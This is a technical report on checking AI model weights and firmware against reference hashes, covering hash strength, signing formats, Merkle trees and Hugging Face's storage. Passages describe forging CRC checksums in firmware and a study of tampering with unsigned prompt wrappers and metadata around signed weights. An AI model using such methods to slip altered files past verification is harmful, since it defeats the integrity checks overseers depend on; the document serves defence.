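# Checking AI model weights and firmware against reference hashes: what a match proves, and the risks from lost references and hash collisions

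## Hashes, reference values and reference copies

Hash verification checks whether a file still has exactly the content it had at an earlier time. Someone computes a short number from the file, called its digest, and records it. Later, someone computes the digest of the file then in use and compares the two. Software distributors have long used this method to catch damaged or altered downloads. It works equally well for the weights of a trained AI model and the firmware of the machines that run it, both of which matter to the security and oversight of AI systems.

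Model weights are the numbers a neural network uses to turn its input into its output. Training adjusts them until the network performs well. A large language model has billions of weights, sometimes more than a trillion, stored in one or more very large binary files. Firmware is software that a manufacturer puts into a device's own memory chips, where it starts and controls the hardware before any operating system loads. A server in a data centre has separate firmware for its main board, network cards, AI accelerators and other parts. In this report, an *artefact* is the thing being checked, either a set of model files or a firmware image.

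Nobody can confirm that a weights file or firmware image is the right one by reading it. A model's behaviour comes from all its weights acting together, so a person reading them could not tell the model from a copy that someone had retrained slightly to misbehave. Firmware is easier to read in principle because it consists of instructions, but manufacturers mostly ship it as machine code without the source, and a specialist can spend weeks on a single image. Comparing a file bit by bit with a known good copy would show whether the two are identical, but the checker would need the whole good copy every time, which is awkward for a file of several terabytes and often impossible for a secret one.

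### What a hash function does

*Hash Functions and Data Integrity* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1996) defines a hash function, in the broadest sense, as any function that compresses an input of any length to a fixed number of bits and is easy to compute. The output is called the digest. The specification is public and there is no secret key, so two strangers who hash the same file get the same digest.

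Most checks of this kind today use SHA-256, a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its digest is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The procedure in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) first pads the file to a whole number of 512-bit blocks. It then starts from a fixed 256-bit value and mixes in each block in order, using shifts, additions and logical operations. The value after the last block is the digest. The input must be shorter than 2^64 bits, about 2.3 million terabytes, which is far larger than any model file.

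NIST adds that any change to the input will, with very high probability, produce a different digest. This cannot be certain, because there are far more possible files than possible digests, so many files must share the same digest. According to Menezes and colleagues, if a function's outputs behave as if they were random, about 2^(*t* − *n*) of all *t*-bit files map to each *n*-bit digest, and two files picked at random have the same digest with probability 2^(−*n*), however long they are. Every hash function therefore has an enormous number of collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same digest. A hash function is *cryptographic* if nobody can feasibly find these collisions.

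### Why a checksum is not enough

Many file formats and devices use a checksum, a simpler short value meant to detect accidental changes. The most basic version adds up all the 32-bit words of a file and keeps the last 32 bits of the sum. Anyone can alter the file without changing this checksum by adding one to a word and subtracting one from another.

CRC32, the most popular version of the cyclic redundancy check, is much better against noise. It treats the bits of the file as the coefficients of a large polynomial, divides that by a fixed polynomial, and keeps the 32-bit remainder. According to *Reversing CRC* (Stigge, Plötz and colleagues, 2006), it provably detects some common transmission errors, such as one or two flipped bits or a short burst of them, and it runs very fast. Most of the paper, however, explains how to give a file any chosen CRC. This is possible because the division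 is linear, which means that if two files of equal length are combined bit by bit with exclusive-or, the remainder of the result is the exclusive-or of their remainders. A forger can therefore work out in advance how each changed bit will affect the checksum. If the forger appends four bytes, the new remainder depends only on the old remainder and those bytes, so the forger can find the right bytes by solving an equation, without any searching. With a little more algebra, the four bytes can go anywhere in the file.

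Stigge and colleagues mention firmware with a hard-wired checksum as one case where someone might want to force a checksum to a chosen value. An attacker could insert code into an image and then set four bytes of unused padding so that the old checksum still matches. The attacker doesn't need to understand the mathematics, because Project Nayuki's *Forcing a file's CRC to any value* provides a ready-made program that overwrites four bytes at a chosen position and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. In a weights file, four bytes hold one or two of the billions of numbers.

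The difference is easy to miss because the tools look alike. Void Linux's *cksum(1)* manual page, which documents a common command for printing and verifying file checksums, lists the 32-bit CRC as the default and other digest types as an option. An administrator who runs the command without options can detect damage from a failing disk but has no protection against forgery.

### Three kinds of resistance

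Cryptographers use three properties to describe the attacks a hash function must withstand. The definitions in the table follow NIST's *Hash Functions*. The estimates of the attacker's work assume that the attacker knows no flaw in the function and can only hash one candidate file after another.

| Property | What the attacker starts from | What the attacker must find | Trials for a *b*-bit digest | Trials for SHA-256 |
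|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | A digest, without the file | Any file with that digest | about 2^*b* | about 2^256 |
| Second-preimage resistance | A given file | A different file with the same digest | about 2^*b* | about 2^256, fewer for long files |
| Collision resistance | Free choice of both files | Any two different files with the same digest | about 2^(*b*/2) | about 2^128 |

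Finding a collision takes so much less computation because each new file can match any of the earlier ones, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of files. For SHA-256, even a collision search is infeasible by brute force. A machine computing a billion billion digests per second would need roughly eleven trillion years to compute 2^128 of them.

Each property stops a different attacker. If a company publishes the digest of a secret model, preimage resistance prevents an outsider who has only that digest from recovering the weights or producing any other file that matches it. Second-preimage resistance prevents an intruder on a download server, who has the genuine file, from making an altered version that passes the same check. Collision resistance matters when the attacker supplies the original artefact. Without it, a dishonest vendor could prepare two firmware images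 with the same digest, give the harmless one to a reviewer, and install the other after the reviewer has recorded the digest.

Menezes and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a hash function should be collision resistant if an untrusted party controls the exact content of its input. Otherwise, preimage and second-preimage resistance are enough, as when someone stores a file and later retrieves it. An AI developer whose own model is under inspection is an untrusted party, so the relevant strength of SHA-256 is its 128-bit collision resistance, not its 256-bit preimage resistance.

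A generic second-preimage attack on SHA-256 takes less work when the file is very long. SHA-256 processes a file block by block, producing an intermediate value after each one, and an attacker can try to match any of these values. NIST therefore lists its second-preimage strength as 256 − *L*(*M*) bits, where *L*(*M*) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. A one-terabyte file has about 16 billion blocks, so *L*(*M*) is about 34 and the strength is about 222 bits. This is still far above the 128 bits for collisions, so the reduction has no practical consequence today. For SHA-384 and for SHA3-256, which has a newer design, NIST lists the full digest length regardless of file size.

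These figures assume the function has no known weakness, and a function can lose one property while keeping the others. SHA-1, an older standard with a 160-bit digest, should offer 80 bits of collision strength. NIST now rates it below 80 bits against collisions but still lists 160 bits against preimages. It has disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures since the end of 2013, and NIST (2023) has decided to remove the algorithm from the standard at the next revision.

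Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision resistant, so confidence in it rests on the failure of many capable people to break it. It is not even clear what a proof would state. Rogaway and Shrimpton's *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* points out that for any fixed function with more inputs than outputs, a short, fast program exists that prints a collision, because the two colliding inputs can be written into it. People may be unable to find that program, but they know of no way to express this inability as a mathematical property of the function. The paper also shows that familiar claims about the three properties depend on the exact definitions. Textbooks commonly state that collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance, but this holds under two of the paper's formal versions of second-preimage resistance and fails under a third.

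### The value and the copy

A *reference value* is the digest recorded for later comparison. A *reference copy* is the stored bytes of the original artefact, from which anyone can recompute the reference value. A *reference store* is a system that keeps values, copies or both. People often call all of these "the reference", and the confusion does harm because looking after a value has almost nothing in common with looking after a copy.

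A SHA-256 reference value is 32 bytes. It fits in a contract, on a sheet of paper in a safe, or in an email to twenty institutions, and it is easy to duplicate. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each needs a reference copy of two terabytes, more than sixty billion times as much. If the weights are a trade secret, or dangerous in the wrong hands, every additional copy is another place someone could steal them from. The owner therefore has good reason to distribute the reference value widely but keep only a few reference copies.

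A reference value cannot replace a reference copy. Preimage resistance keeps anyone from finding a file that matches the value and, more fundamentally, the digest does not contain enough information to reconstruct the model. A two-terabyte file has 16 trillion bits, so by the count that Menezes and colleagues give, about 2 to the power of (16 trillion minus 256) files of that size share each 256-bit digest. Even someone with unlimited computing power who listed them all could not tell from the digest which one was the model. Someone who has lost the copy but kept the value can recognise the artefact if another party supplies it, but cannot rebuild it. If only the value is lost, hashing the intact copy restores it.

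A person can recover a file from its digest only by already having the file. Menezes and colleagues note that an adversary can always hash a small set of likely inputs beforehand and look up the result. A manufacturer may have released only a few dozen firmware images for a given device, and anyone who has collected them can tell from a digest alone which version it belongs to. Outsiders can't identify unpublished weights from a digest in this way, but someone with a leaked copy can use the digest to confirm that the copy is genuine.

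### Record, recompute, compare

The check itself has three steps.

1. *Record.* At a time when the artefact is in the state that matters, say just after a review, someone computes its digest and stores this as the reference value, together with the name of the hash function. The name is necessary because SHA-256, SHA-512/256 and SHA3-256 all return 256 bits, and the length of a digest does not give away which of them produced it.
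2. *Recompute.* Later, someone runs the same function over the artefact now in use. This takes one complete read of the data.
3. *Compare.* If the new digest equals the reference value, there is a match. Any difference at all is a mismatch.

As Menezes and colleagues describe this procedure, the file needs no protection between the time its hash is recorded and the time it is recomputed, so it can be stored on an untrusted disk or sent over an untrusted network. The reference value does need protection, because an attacker who can overwrite it can make any file match. The method therefore reduces the problem of protecting a large file to that of protecting a small value.

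A careless comparison can undo the protection of a strong hash. A person who compares digests by eye and stops after the first eight hexadecimal characters has checked only 32 bits, and an attacker needs only about four billion trials to produce an altered file that matches them. The hashing program must also be trustworthy, because a tampered one can print any digest an attacker chooses. NIST warns in the standard that conforming to it does not make a particular implementation secure. Even when the check is done properly, a match does not show that the original file was safe.

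### What a signature adds

Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest on a web page is no evidence of who posted it. An intruder who controls the site can replace both the file and its digest, and every visitor who checks the file will then get a match.

A digital signature deals with this by tying the digest to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the digest to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. Nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes without the private key, so the intruder on the web site can still swap the file but cannot sign the new digest. A valid signature therefore shows which key was used to vouch for the reference value. How reliably that identifies the signer depends on how carefully the signer guards the private key and how good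 the checker's grounds are for believing whose key it is.

A signature on a digest applies to every file with that digest, so the signature is no more secure than the hash function. Menezes and colleagues describe how an adversary could see a signature on one message, find another message with the same digest, and claim that the signer signed the second. If the adversary can choose what the signer signs, any two messages with the same digest are enough.

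Two parties who share a secret key can use a message authentication code instead of a signature. This is a hash function that takes the key as a second input, so only someone with the key can compute a valid output. It is fast and suits a company that checks its own machines. But anyone who can verify such a code can also produce one, so it can't show a third party who vouched for a file. An inspector and a developer who may later disagree about what the developer handed over therefore need a signature.

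## How a model is reduced to one reference value

A published model is a directory of files. Most of the bytes are in the weight shards, which are the files developers split the weights into because a single large file is awkward to store and load. The directory also holds a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the network's layers, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the network processes. A chat model usually has a chat template, which arranges the user's message and any standing instructions in the layout the model expects. Some directories also contain program code that runs when someone loads the model. Changing any of these files can change the model's output, so the reference value has to cover all of them.

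A model can be reduced to one reference value by hashing a manifest, which lists the path and digest of every file. The list needs a fixed order, since two computers may return the same directory in different orders, and it needs the paths, since otherwise someone could rename a file unnoticed. Joining the files end to end and hashing the result would also give one value, but the joined bytes do not show where one file stops and the next begins. Someone could therefore move a line from the end of one file to the start of the next without changing the digest. A mismatch would also not show which file had changed. The manifest avoids both problems because it records a separate digest for each file.

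### A Merkle tree on four blocks

A manifest still treats each file as a whole, so checking a few kilobytes of a 5 GB shard means reading all 5 GB. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing small blocks and then hashing the digests together in pairs. Take a file cut into four equal blocks, B1 to B4, and write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings:

- h1 = H(B1), h2 = H(B2), h3 = H(B3), h4 = H(B4)
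- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The root is the reference value. Altering B3 normally changes h3, h34 and the root, while h1, h2, h4 and h12 are unaffected. The root would stay the same only if H gave the same digest for two different inputs at one of those three steps. That would be a collision in H, so forging the model this way is at least as hard as finding a collision.

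Suppose a checker has only the root and wants to check B3. The checker needs B3, h4 and h12. The checker hashes B3 to get h3, joins h3 with h4 and hashes them to get h34, then joins h12 with h34, hashes them and compares the result with the root. An untrusted party can supply h4 and h12, because wrong values would produce a result that doesn't match the root. Each doubling of the number of blocks adds one digest to the list the checker needs. A 140 GB model cut into blocks of 8,192 bytes has about 17 million blocks, and the list for any one block is 25 digests, or 800 bytes.

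*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes two further advantages. When one block changes, only the hashes on the path from that block to the root need recomputing. Many processors can also hash blocks at once because the blocks are independent, whereas ordinary SHA-256 has to process a file in order.

The root depends on the block size and the rule for levels with an odd number of digests, as well as on the file and the hash function. Gan and Ghodsi's version adds a padding entry to such levels. In the simple construction above, a file with only two blocks, h1 ‖ h2 and h3 ‖ h4, has the same root as the original four-block file. A designer can prevent this by putting one prefix before data blocks and another before joined digests, or by recording the file's length with the root. Anyone who stores a Merkle root as a reference value must therefore also store the tree's rules. The root will not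 match the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The most developed public format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a manifest of every file in the model with its cryptographic hash, an optional section for notes, and one digital signature over the whole manifest. The signature is *detached*, meaning it is in a separate file and the model's files stay unchanged, so a publisher can sign a model already on a server without repackaging it.

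OMS uses the signature file format of Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Gan and Ghodsi describe three layers in this format. The innermost layer is a statement that ties names to digests. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives each entry a name, a hash algorithm and a value. An envelope around the statement carries the signature. The outer bundle adds the material needed to verify the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

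The command-line tool in Sigstore's *model transparency* has a `digest` command that prints a single digest for a model directory without signing it. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by the contributor ralphbean on the project's issue tracker, describes how each signed statement about a model can identify it by this digest, the root hash, as the model moves from its developer to a hub and then to a company.

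Signers using OMS can choose their key system. A bare key pair is the simplest, but the checker has to get the public key separately. A self-signed certificate attaches a name to the key, but only the signer vouches for that name. A company with its own certificate authority can use it to certify each signing key. The software can also use keys in PKCS #11 devices, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*. These are typically hardware modules that sign data without releasing the private key.

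The fourth option, "keyless" signing, uses a key that nobody has to look after. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the sequence. The training system proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate are then recorded in a transparency log that outsiders can monitor, so a rogue employee who signed a model in the company's name would leave an entry there. The publisher stores the certificate and a proof of the log entry with the model so that users can still check the signature after the certificate expires. A developer who does not want a public record of each signing of an unreleased model can use OMS with a private Sigstore instance, though outsiders cannot spot a rogue signature if they cannot read the log.

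Verification goes as follows.

1. The checker obtains the model, the signature file and, preferably by a separate route, the signer's public key, certificate or expected identity.
2. The program tests the signature on the manifest. With keyless signing it also tests that the certificate belongs to the expected identity.
3. It recomputes the digest of each file and compares it with the manifest.
4. It looks for files that are in the directory but not in the manifest, or the reverse.

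A failure at any step counts as a mismatch for the whole model. Some failures have harmless causes. For example, an ordinary download with the version-control program git can leave small placeholders where the weights should be. IBM, which signs its Granite language models, therefore tells users to confirm that they have downloaded the tensor files with git-lfs, a tool for large files, before they verify a model. IBM's verification command also excludes two paths that belong to git rather than the model. Such exclusions are often necessary, but the check does not cover the excluded files.

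NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives similar instructions for models from NGC, the company's online catalogue, and also recommends checking the hash of the verification tool. It gives too little attention to the risk of having users download the certificate from NVIDIA's own NGC server at the time of the check. An intruder who controlled both the catalogue and that server could supply an altered model with a new signature and a matching certificate. A user who obtained the certificate earlier, or compares it with a copy from elsewhere, is much harder to fool.

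### Who signs models

NVIDIA says it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, so the signature can reveal changes made to the files afterwards but not changes made between training and release. One signed entry is a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows which files NVIDIA published, but a user would need a reference value from Meta to check whether they are the files Meta released.

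OpenSSF describes another arrangement, a prototype on Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that automatically signs the models authors upload. Authors have no extra work to do, which should help adoption, but again the signature can only show whether the files have changed since upload. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing models during training, then checking them when they reach a hub, when someone selects them for deployment, and when a developer uses them as the starting point for a new model.

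It is unclear how many of the models in use in 2026 have such a signature. The announcements name publishers but give no counts and do not report how often users run the check. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) states that publishers on open model hubs rarely sign a complete release.

### What changes the digest but not the model

A file digest depends on every byte, including bytes that make no difference to the network. Suppose a developer has 140 GB of weights in 28 shards of 5 GB and saves them again in 14 shards of 10 GB. The weights are the same, but none of the new files' digests appear in the old manifest. Converting the weights to another file format or writing the layers in a different order has the same effect. Even correcting a spelling in the description file, or opening a configuration file in a text editor that replaces its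 line endings and saving it, changes the single value for the whole model. The check is working properly in these cases because the files are different, but the checker cannot tell from the mismatch whether the difference matters.

The alternative is to hash tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, for instance the weight matrix of one layer, and a program that loads a model ends up with the same tensors however the developer divided them among files. The two methods react differently to common changes:

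| Change | Digests of files | Digests of tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters one weight | Change | Change |
| Someone saves the same weights in another file format | Change | Stay the same |
| Someone divides the same weights into smaller shards | Change | Stay the same |
| Someone edits a note in the header of a weights file | Change | Stay the same |
| Someone edits the chat template | Change | Stay the same |
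| Someone rounds the weights to fewer bits | Change | Change |

Tensor hashing is also useful in audits. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, can produce a digest for each layer as well as one for the whole model. If a developer claims to have fine-tuned only the last few layers, a checker can test this by comparing the digests of the original and fine-tuned models layer by layer.

Hashing tensors also needs more rules than hashing files. Everyone has to agree on the order of the tensors and on how numbers become bytes, and a loading program that merges two matrices into one for speed will produce different digests. Sentry's published algorithms hash the contents of the tensors but not their names or shapes, so the same numbers could give the same digest whether they form a 2-by-8 or a 4-by-4 matrix. A cautious design would also hash each tensor's name, shape and number type. The manual for Sigstore's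 *model_signing*, the reference software for OMS, mentions tensors as a possible unit to hash, but the library supports only files and slices of files.

The strongest reason to keep file digests is that tensor digests cannot detect a new chat template or altered program code (fifth row of the table). A developer who expects to change formats can record both a file digest for the directory as released and a tensor digest for the numbers in it.

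### Files that the signature leaves out

Arif and colleagues studied what can happen when a publisher signs the weights but leaves the surrounding text files unsigned. They concentrated on the *wrapper*, the template or script that builds the prompt and processes the model's answer before the user sees it, and the *metadata*, the configuration files that the wrapper reads. In their scenario, a malicious developer takes a genuine model, changes only these files and uploads the package again. The change takes effect only when the altered wrapper and metadata are present together, which makes it hard to find by inspecting either one alone. For safety, they used harmless changes, such as adding a banner or disclaimer to the answer.

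They tested this on fifteen language and vision-language models. In the five main models, the altered behaviour appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of cases without any defence, and in 75 to 82 per cent when the signature covered the weights but not the wrapper and metadata. The other ten models gave similar results.

The signature did not cause the drop. A signature on the weights does not protect a file it does not cover, and the unmodified weights would have passed verification every time. The paper classes partial signing as a defence that does not block the mechanism. Arif and colleagues attribute values below 100 per cent to how answers are formatted, parsed and filtered.

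They conclude that signing the whole bundle closes the gap, provided that the user verifies the bundle when running the model. They argue this "by construction" and did not measure it, but the argument is sound, because any edit to a wrapper in the manifest changes its digest. The protection also depends on whose signature the user accepts. The malicious developer could sign the altered bundle with their own key, and the signature would be valid, so the user has to require a signature from the original publisher.

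Full signing is awkward for teams that keep editing their templates after release. For them the paper proposes a program that runs each time the model does. It removes comments and extra spaces from the wrapper in use, hashes the result, and compares the digest with a trusted one. In the researchers' deployment, this stopped the attack and added less than half a per cent to the response time. A clean-up rule that is too strict will block the model over harmless formatting changes, while one that is too loose may let a change in meaning get through.

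### How long the check takes

A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each occupies 140 GB, which takes 70 seconds to hash in a single pass at 2 GB per second. A model with a trillion parameters at the same precision would take about 17 minutes. A manifest makes it easy to divide the work, and even one large file can be divided. According to Sigstore's benchmark notes, an early version of the OMS software split the data into 1 GB slices and hashed them on several processor cores at once. Disk speed then becomes the likely limit.

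Published estimates of hashing speed on ordinary processors vary a good deal. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256 would take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. They also say that 100 GB can require several minutes, although at those speeds it would take 36 to 72 seconds. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, an older model that takes up 8.6 GB in their tests. That is about 0.33 GB per second, a speed at which 140 GB would take seven minutes, but they measured it with the slowest hash function they tried.

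A minute or so is negligible for a yearly inspection, or for a server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it matters more to an operator who starts new servers many times a day or wants a check before every use. Gan and Ghodsi argue for frequent checks because insiders can tamper with stored models, and cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. An attacker may also be able to swap the file's contents after the check if a program hashes the file on disk and then reads it again into the GPU, the accelerator chip that runs the model.

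Sentry hashes the weights after they have reached GPU memory. One GPU program gives each thread a block of 8,192 bytes to hash, and a second combines the digests in pairs until only the root digest remains. PyTorch, a common framework for running models, scatters the layers across memory. Copying them into one continuous region before hashing works, but doubles the memory the model needs. Sentry's "in-place" version instead uses a table of addresses to read each layer where it is. For GPT2-XL, this takes 54 MB of extra memory instead of 8.6 GB.

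On a workstation GPU, the in-place version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as Sigstore's method on the main processor. The top figure is for SHA3, which ordinary processors compute slowly. For SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, the gain across all Sentry's versions and models ranged from 1.1 to 30 times, and reached 52 times for GPT2-XL on a data-centre GPU. GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, was the largest model tested. It fits on one GPU, so the results do not show how the method performs on a model spread over dozens.

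Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, propose a method for these larger models. If a model exceeds the GPU's memory, their method loads and hashes it one chunk at a time, freeing the memory after each chunk, then builds a Merkle tree from the chunk digests. Several GPUs can each hash their own part, and after fine-tuning the system can reuse the branches of the tree that have not changed. They say that this cuts the check of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they give no timings. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require more than 1,000 GB per second. Yet they put the connection between main memory and the GPU at 32 GB per second. Transferring 140 GB at that speed takes over four seconds, so the claim could hold only for weights already in GPU memory.

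An outsider still has to trust the program that computes the hash, however fast it is. Spoczynski and Melara want the hardware to supply attestation, a signed report of what the device measured, but they leave this to TDX Connect, an Intel technology that would extend the protected part of a server to its GPUs. In Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi assume that the person running the check is honest. That is reasonable for a company protecting its own models, but not for an inspector who has to rely on the company's machines.

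## How content-addressed storage holds model files

A manifest lets someone check whether a model is the right one after fetching it. Most storage systems fetch files by name or location, and the same path can return different files at different times. Content-addressed storage uses the digest of the data as its address, so every request includes the reference value needed to check the returned data.

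### The digest as the address

To store data, a client program sends it to a server, which computes the digest and looks it up in an index. If the digest is new, the server saves the data. If the digest is already in the index, the server has the data and saves nothing, which is called deduplication. The client keeps the digest. To read the data back, the client sends the digest, hashes the bytes it receives and compares the result with the digest it sent.

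The bytes can come from the original server, a company's cache or a stranger's laptop, because altered bytes produce a hash mismatch. A hostile source can still refuse to answer or send junk data, so the check doesn't guarantee that the correct file will arrive.

Quinlan and Dorward (2002) described Venti, an archive they built at Bell Labs for the Plan 9 operating system, and much of the later work follows it. Venti addressed blocks of up to 52 KB by their SHA-1 digests, at a time when nobody knew of a SHA-1 collision. Quinlan and Dorward mention an earlier store that also used hashes as addresses, the Stanford Archival Vault. It identified its files by a CRC, so anyone could have made a different file to fit an existing address.

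The client stores anything larger than one block as a Merkle tree, including the digests, and needs to keep only the root. The archiving program vac saved this root in a 45-byte file, however large the archived directory was. A new version of a file can reuse every unchanged part of the old tree. According to *Backups, heal thyself* (2008), changing one block of a big file means writing that block and probably five or so others that point to it.

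Nobody could overwrite a Venti block, since changed data had a different digest and so a different address, and Venti had no way to delete anything. Quinlan and Dorward argued that disks were growing fast enough to make deletion unnecessary, and they tested this on about ten years of daily snapshots from two file servers. Removing duplicate blocks reduced the archives by 28 and 31 per cent. With compression and tighter packing, the reductions rose to 60 and 76 per cent, and one server's whole archive took only slightly more space than its current files.

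In Venti, any logged-in client could read every block whose digest it knew, and a root digest gave access to the whole tree. A developer who kept secret weights in such a store and published the root digest as a reference value would therefore give every user of the server access to the weights. Keeping the weights secret requires either separate access control or a published reference value that does not work as an address.

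### Git LFS pointer files

The company Hugging Face runs the Hub, a large website for sharing AI models and datasets. Each model on the Hub has a repository managed with Git, a program that records successive versions of a set of files. Each recorded version is called a *commit*, and Git identifies it by a digest that depends on all the files in it. Anyone who copies a repository normally receives every old version too, which works well for source code but is impractical when each version has many gigabytes of weights.

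Git Large File Storage (LFS) stores large files elsewhere and puts a small text file, called a pointer, in the repository for each one. The example in GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage* has three lines, which give the version of the pointer format, the SHA-256 digest of the real file, and its size (84,977,953 bytes). The Git LFS specification limits pointers to less than 1,024 bytes and allows only one valid way to write each. The same large file therefore always produces the same pointer, and Git gives that pointer the same digest. These pointers are the placeholders that users can get if they download an IBM Granite model without git-lfs.

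The second line of a pointer contains a reference hash for the weights. A user can hash the downloaded weights with any SHA-256 program and compare the two values. Because the commit includes the pointer, the commit's digest also depends on the weights, although Git never reads them.

LFS only recognises duplicates of whole files. According to Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024), anyone who edits one line of metadata in a model file of several gigabytes must upload the whole file again, and the server must keep both versions. The Hub held over 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) in LFS at the time. Hugging Face had bought a start-up called XetHub in August 2024 to replace LFS. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reports that 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes moved to the new system, Xet, within six months.

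Hugging Face kept pointer files when it moved from LFS to Xet. Its *Xet History & Overview* explains that a Xet pointer has the same information as an LFS pointer, including the SHA-256 digest, plus a second digest that locates the file in Xet storage.

### How Xet stores a file

The most complete public description is *XET* (Denis, 2026), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard. An upload goes through six steps.

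1. *Cut the file into chunks.* The client reads the file byte by byte and updates a 64-bit number, *h*, called a rolling hash. For each byte *b* it doubles *h* and adds an entry from a fixed table, *h* ← 2*h* + T[*b*], keeping the last 64 bits. It ends the chunk when the top 16 bits of *h* are all zero.
2. *Hash each chunk.* The client uses BLAKE3, a fast cryptographic hash function with a 256-bit digest.
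3. *Look for duplicates.* It compares the digests with those it has already met in this upload, then with a local record of earlier uploads, and finally asks the server about a small sample.
4. *Pack the new chunks.* It compresses them and groups them into containers called xorbs, which hold up to 64 MB and 8,192 chunks each. A xorb's address is the root of a Merkle tree over its chunk digests.
5. *Compute the file hash.* The client builds another tree over the digests of all the file's chunks, old and new, and hashes the root once more.
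6. *Register the file.* After uploading the xorbs, the client sends a *shard*, a record that lists which run of chunks in which xorb makes up each part of the file.

The rolling hash in the first step only decides where to cut and has no security function. For random-looking data, 16 given bits of the hash are all zero at about one position in 65,536, so chunks average roughly 64 KB. Xet also keeps chunks between 8 KB and 128 KB, though the last chunk of a file can be smaller.

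This method keeps most cuts in place after an edit. Each doubling of the 64-bit number *h* moves the contribution of earlier bytes one bit to the left, so a byte no longer affects *h* after 64 doublings. Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm* notes that *h* depends only on the last 64 bytes as a result. If someone adds a line to the header at the start of a weights file, every later byte moves, but the same 64-byte sequences still produce cuts, and the old chunks usually reappear after the first chunk or so. With fixed 64 KB blocks, every block after the insertion would be new. Quinlan and Dorward recognised this limitation in Venti and suggested cutting by content instead.

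Cutting by content also helps when a developer saves the same weights in shards of a different size. The new files contain the same long runs of bytes, so the client can find most of their chunks already in storage.

Grouping chunks into xorbs reduces the number of requests. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* points out that a 1 GB file, which has about 16,000 chunks, would need as many requests if each chunk were fetched separately. Asking the server about every chunk during an upload would be just as wasteful, so the client asks only about the first chunk of a file and those whose digests meet a condition that about one in 1,024 satisfies. If the server recognises one of these, it returns a list that also covers many neighbouring chunks.

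To download a file, the client sends the file hash and receives an ordered list of chunk ranges with temporary web addresses. It fetches the ranges, decompresses the chunks and joins them. It can then cut and hash the result as the uploader did and compare the file hashes. A wrong list from the server would cause a mismatch, so the client does not have to trust it. But Denis only recommends this check "when possible", and a client that skips it still conforms to the draft. A user who needs certainty should hash the finished file independently.

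Older download programs can't handle files stored as chunks. Hugging Face's *Backward Compatibility with LFS* describes a bridge that rebuilds the file on the server and gives these programs a single address to download it from. Users can still check the file against the SHA-256 digest in the pointer.

Every large file in Xet has two digests, and the SHA-256 digest is the better long-term reference. Any standard tool can compute it, while the Xet file hash also depends on the table, the size limits and the shape of the tree. Xet's file formats do not record which set of rules was used. Xet also prints its digests with the bytes of each eight-byte group reversed, so a correct digest printed in the usual order looks like a mismatch.

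### A 50 GB model with 2 per cent changed

Suppose a developer uploads a 50 GB model, changes 1 GB of it in one continuous region, and uploads it again. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* gives a figure of 312,500 chunks of 64 KB for a 20 GB file, so this model has about 781,250. The change affects about 15,625 of them, plus perhaps one or two at the edges. The client uploads about 1 GB in 16 xorbs, and the two versions take up 51 GB before compression, compared with 100 GB in Git LFS.

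The actual saving may be slightly smaller, because Xet does not reuse every duplicate. A file scattered in tiny pieces over thousands of xorbs is slow to read. Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* therefore suggests storing some duplicates again and reusing chunks only in runs of a minimum length, such as eight or more.

Suppose the developer changes 2 per cent of the weights, scattered at random over the whole model. At two bytes per weight, a chunk holds 32,000 weights, and the client can reuse it only if none of them has changed. The probability of this is 0.98^32,000, or less than 1 in 10^280, so every chunk is new and the second version takes up another 50 GB.

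Far smaller changes also require large uploads when they are scattered. If one weight in a million changes, only 50 KB of data is different, but it falls in about 24,600 different chunks, so the client has to upload nearly 1.6 GB.

Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) usually resembles the scattered case. Training that updates all the layers slightly changes weights throughout the file. Some changes are so small that they disappear when the program rounds the weights to 16 bits, but a chunk stays the same only if this happens to all 32,000 of its weights. If the developer freezes most layers, those layers stay identical, so many more chunks are unchanged.

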